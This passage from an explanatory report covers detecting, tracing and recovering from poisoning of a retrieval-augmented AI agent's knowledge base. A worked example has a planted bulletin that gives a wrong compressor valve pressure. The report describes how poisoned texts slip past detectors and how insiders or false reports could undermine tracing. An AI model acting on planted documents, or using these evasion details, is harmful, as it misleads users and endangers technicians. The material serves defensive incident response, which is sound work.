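It is a poor fit for the compressor case. Even at the sensitive setting, the suspicious words must appear in three of the five retrieved documents, so a single poisoned bulletin would probably go undetected. It can also raise false alarms when genuine documents agree. On 17 questions where at least three clean passages supported the right answer, the false-alarm rate was 39%. Adding correct entries for dangerous settings could therefore trigger it, as it could with TrustRAG's clustering.

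### From the wrong answer to the account

Suppose a technician reports the 13 bar answer 30 days after the upload. Investigators can trace that answer to its source only if the company was already keeping the right logs.

| Step | What investigators need to know | Logs that must already exist |
|---|---|---|
| Find the answer | What the agent sent, and why the gate delivered it | Question, full prompt, answer, model version and gate decision |
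| Find the chunks | What the model read | Identifier, exact text and position of each chunk in the prompt |
| Find the document | Which version supplied the chunk | Document identifier and checksum for each chunk, and a record of each index rebuild |
| Find the account | Who supplied and approved the document | Uploads, edits, deletions and approvals |
| Find the other answers | Who else received an answer based on it | Answers searchable by chunk, with the user's contact details and the machine's serial number |

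The tracing method in *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) uses most of the information in the first two rows. Asking the agent the same question again can't replace this information, because the index may have changed since the original answer.

Investigators should open the poisoned document itself, since one file can contain false entries that look like separate documents. They should also check everything else uploaded from the same account and everything the same reviewer approved. The account's owner may be innocent if someone stole the password.

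The last step can be the largest. If 200 technicians asked about the valve during those 30 days, then at the earlier rates the model would have read the bulletin for 180 of them and drafted 90 answers giving 13 bar. A gate that misses 76% of these would have let about 68 through. Investigators should search by chunk identifier rather than for "13 bar", because some answers may give the pressure as 1.3 megapascals or 189 pounds per square inch.

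An insider may try to erase this trail. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) says that an insider with privileged access can misuse logs and block a return to an earlier version. It suggests defences including audit logs and separation of duties. For the compressor maker, this means nobody who can upload or approve a bulletin should be able to edit the logs.

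### Software that finds the responsible text

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced RAGForensics, which starts from a question and the wrong answer that a user reported:

1. The software retrieves the top five texts for the question.
2. A language model judges whether each text tries to produce the reported answer.
3. The software sets aside the texts that do and retrieves again from the rest.
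4. It stops once it has found five texts that the judge considers harmless.

Tests of RAGForensics covered three attacks and three question sets, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. It missed at most 3.2% of poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of harmless ones. When the attacker disguised the poisoned texts by adding the correct answer, it missed at most 4.7% of them.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, followed it with RAGOrigin, which also searches below the top five texts. If an attacker has planted many documents, removing the first five may let the next five take their place. RAGOrigin ranks the knowledge base by similarity to the question and has the model answer from each group of five texts in turn. It stops when half the groups tested so far do not produce the wrong answer. If only the first group produces 13 bar, the search ends after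 two groups, or ten texts, and if only the first two do, it ends after four.

RAGOrigin then scores each text on three things: its similarity to the question, how well it helps a model predict the question, and how well it helps the model predict the wrong answer. It puts the three scores on a common scale, averages them, and sorts the texts into two clusters, treating the higher-scoring one as poisoned. In the main tests, with nine attacks and five question sets, it missed fewer than 1% of poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 3% of harmless ones. It did about as well on a collection of 16.7 million texts.

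In the same tests, RAGForensics missed 79% of Phantom's poisoned texts on Natural Questions and 87% on HotpotQA. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to instructions in the texts that misled the judge. But all four attacks that defeated RAGForensics were designed to make the system refuse to answer. RAGForensics did well against injections that produced a specific wrong answer, so the weakness may matter less for a bulletin that wrongly gives a pressure of 13 bar.

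Both methods depend on accurate reports because they trace an answer to its source without checking whether the answer is false. If someone reports the correct setting of 10 bar as an error, the software will probably identify the manual as the poisoned document. The RAGOrigin paper acknowledges that an attacker could use false reports to get genuine documents removed and recommends that a person check the results.

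A reported error may also have nothing to do with poisoning. RAGForensics removes the suspect texts and asks the question again. If the wrong answer remains, it rules out an attack. RAGOrigin proposes asking the question without any documents and attributing the error to the model if it gives the same wrong answer. This identified 97% of the ordinary errors in its test. An outdated but genuine manual could still look like poison under either check, since it would also supply the wrong answer.

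#### Finding one altered sentence

Both methods identify whole texts, which is inconvenient if an attacker has changed a single figure in a long, genuine manual. Cui and Liu's method, RAGCharacter, looks for the exact words. It hides one chunk of the logged prompt at a time and has the model answer again. It then repeats this with the sentences and phrases in the most influential chunk, and keeps halving the most influential phrase. A shortcut avoids most of this work when hiding the wrong answer in the prompt is enough to change the model's response.

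Cui and Liu measured how closely the marked characters matched the planted ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Average scores for five attacks ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS-MARCO. The tests covered only answers that matched a false claim in the retrieved text, so they didn't measure how well the method would trace a conclusion that the model drew from several passages.

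If RAGCharacter finds the altered figure in the compressor manual, the company should restore the whole approved version, because the attacker may have changed other figures too. *AttnTrace* (2025) describes another way to find the responsible text, using the model's attention weights.

If its logs are complete, the compressor maker may not need any of this software, because the model read only five chunks and an engineer can compare them with the design file in minutes. Automatic tracing is more useful when an agent reads dozens of chunks per answer or when the attacker has planted many documents.

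### Why deleting the file is not enough

The agent searches an index built from the documents, so deleting a document doesn't necessarily change what the agent reads. *資料投毒與知識庫污染* ("Data Poisoning and Knowledge Base Contamination"; Eric, 2026) demonstrated this in August 2026 with an invented refund policy. The approved version allowed refunds for 30 days. An outside editor then published an unreviewed version that allowed 180 days, and the system indexed it.

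The experiment had 20 runs, five in each of four states. It used one document, one model and a simple keyword search that retrieved a single passage.

| State | Current policy | Policy in the index | Runs in which the model received the 180-day version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 30 days | 30 days | 0 of 5 |
| False version published and indexed | 180 days | 180 days | 5 of 5 |
| False version revoked, index not rebuilt | 30 days | 180 days | 5 of 5 |
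| False version revoked, index rebuilt | 30 days | 30 days | 0 of 5 |

In the third state, an administrator who checked only the list of current documents would have thought the problem was solved. This result follows almost directly from the design, because the index changed only when the experiment rebuilt it. The experiment shows how the failure happens, but not how often in real products. Eric lists failed rebuilds, blocked queues, long-lived caches and incomplete deletions as possible causes.

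A company may have to clear several other places as well.

| Place | What may remain | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | The bulletin's chunks and embeddings | Rebuild from the manifest |
| Caches | Stored answers that give 13 bar | Empty them |
| Summaries and graph descriptions | Claims merged from several documents | Generate them again from approved documents |
| Agent memory | A note that the valve opens at 13 bar | Delete notes from affected conversations |
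| Support tickets | The agent's own wrong answer | Correct the tickets or remove them from the knowledge base |
| Replicas and backups | A full copy of the bulletin | Update the replicas and mark the backups as unsafe to restore |

Graph descriptions need particular care because they carried planted text past the manifest filter in the UK building standards study. Agent memory can also outlast the conversation that created it. Xu and colleagues describe attacks in which poisoned memories affect an agent's answers or actions in later sessions.

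Support tickets can bring the false setting back. If the company indexes closed tickets, the agent's 13 bar answer may become a new document that does not mention the bulletin. The company should correct the tickets before it rebuilds the index.

After the rebuild, a test should check the retrieved passages as well as the answers, because the model might answer 10 bar several times in a row while the bulletin is still among the five passages it receives.

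### Recovery in the compressor case

The company can recover in this order, with different people working on some of the steps at the same time:

1. Send every relief valve question to an engineer, and block the bulletin from retrieval.
2. Save copies of the bulletin, the index and the logs as evidence.
3. Confirm the correct setting in the design file.
4. Find everyone who may have received the wrong setting, and start warning them.
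5. Suspend the uploader's account, and check its other documents.
6. Clear the remaining copies, and rebuild the index from approved documents.
7. Ask about the valve in many different ways, and check both the answers and the retrieved passages.
8. Let the agent answer relief valve questions again, under the usual review rules.

The company should first phone the 68 technicians who received the unreviewed 13 bar setting, without waiting for the rebuild. It should also check the 22 answers that the gate held, because a reviewer who relied on the same bulletin may have approved some of them. Another 90 answers were based on passages that included the bulletin, and messaging the technicians who received them is an easy precaution, because some of those answers may have mentioned both settings.

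An engineer rather than the agent should write the warning, since the agent may still be using a leftover copy of the bulletin. The warning should name the compressor model, give both the wrong and the correct setting, and tell the technician to take every affected machine out of service until a qualified person has reset and tested the valve. A technician who asked once may have used the answer on several compressors. If each of the 68 technicians adjusted three, the company will need to find 204 machines.

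The company should measure progress by the number of machines corrected rather than messages sent, and visit sites that don't reply. It also has reason to keep its answer logs for as long as a wrong setting could go unnoticed. If the first failure comes after six months and the logs go back only 30 days, the company will have to warn every owner of the affected compressor model.
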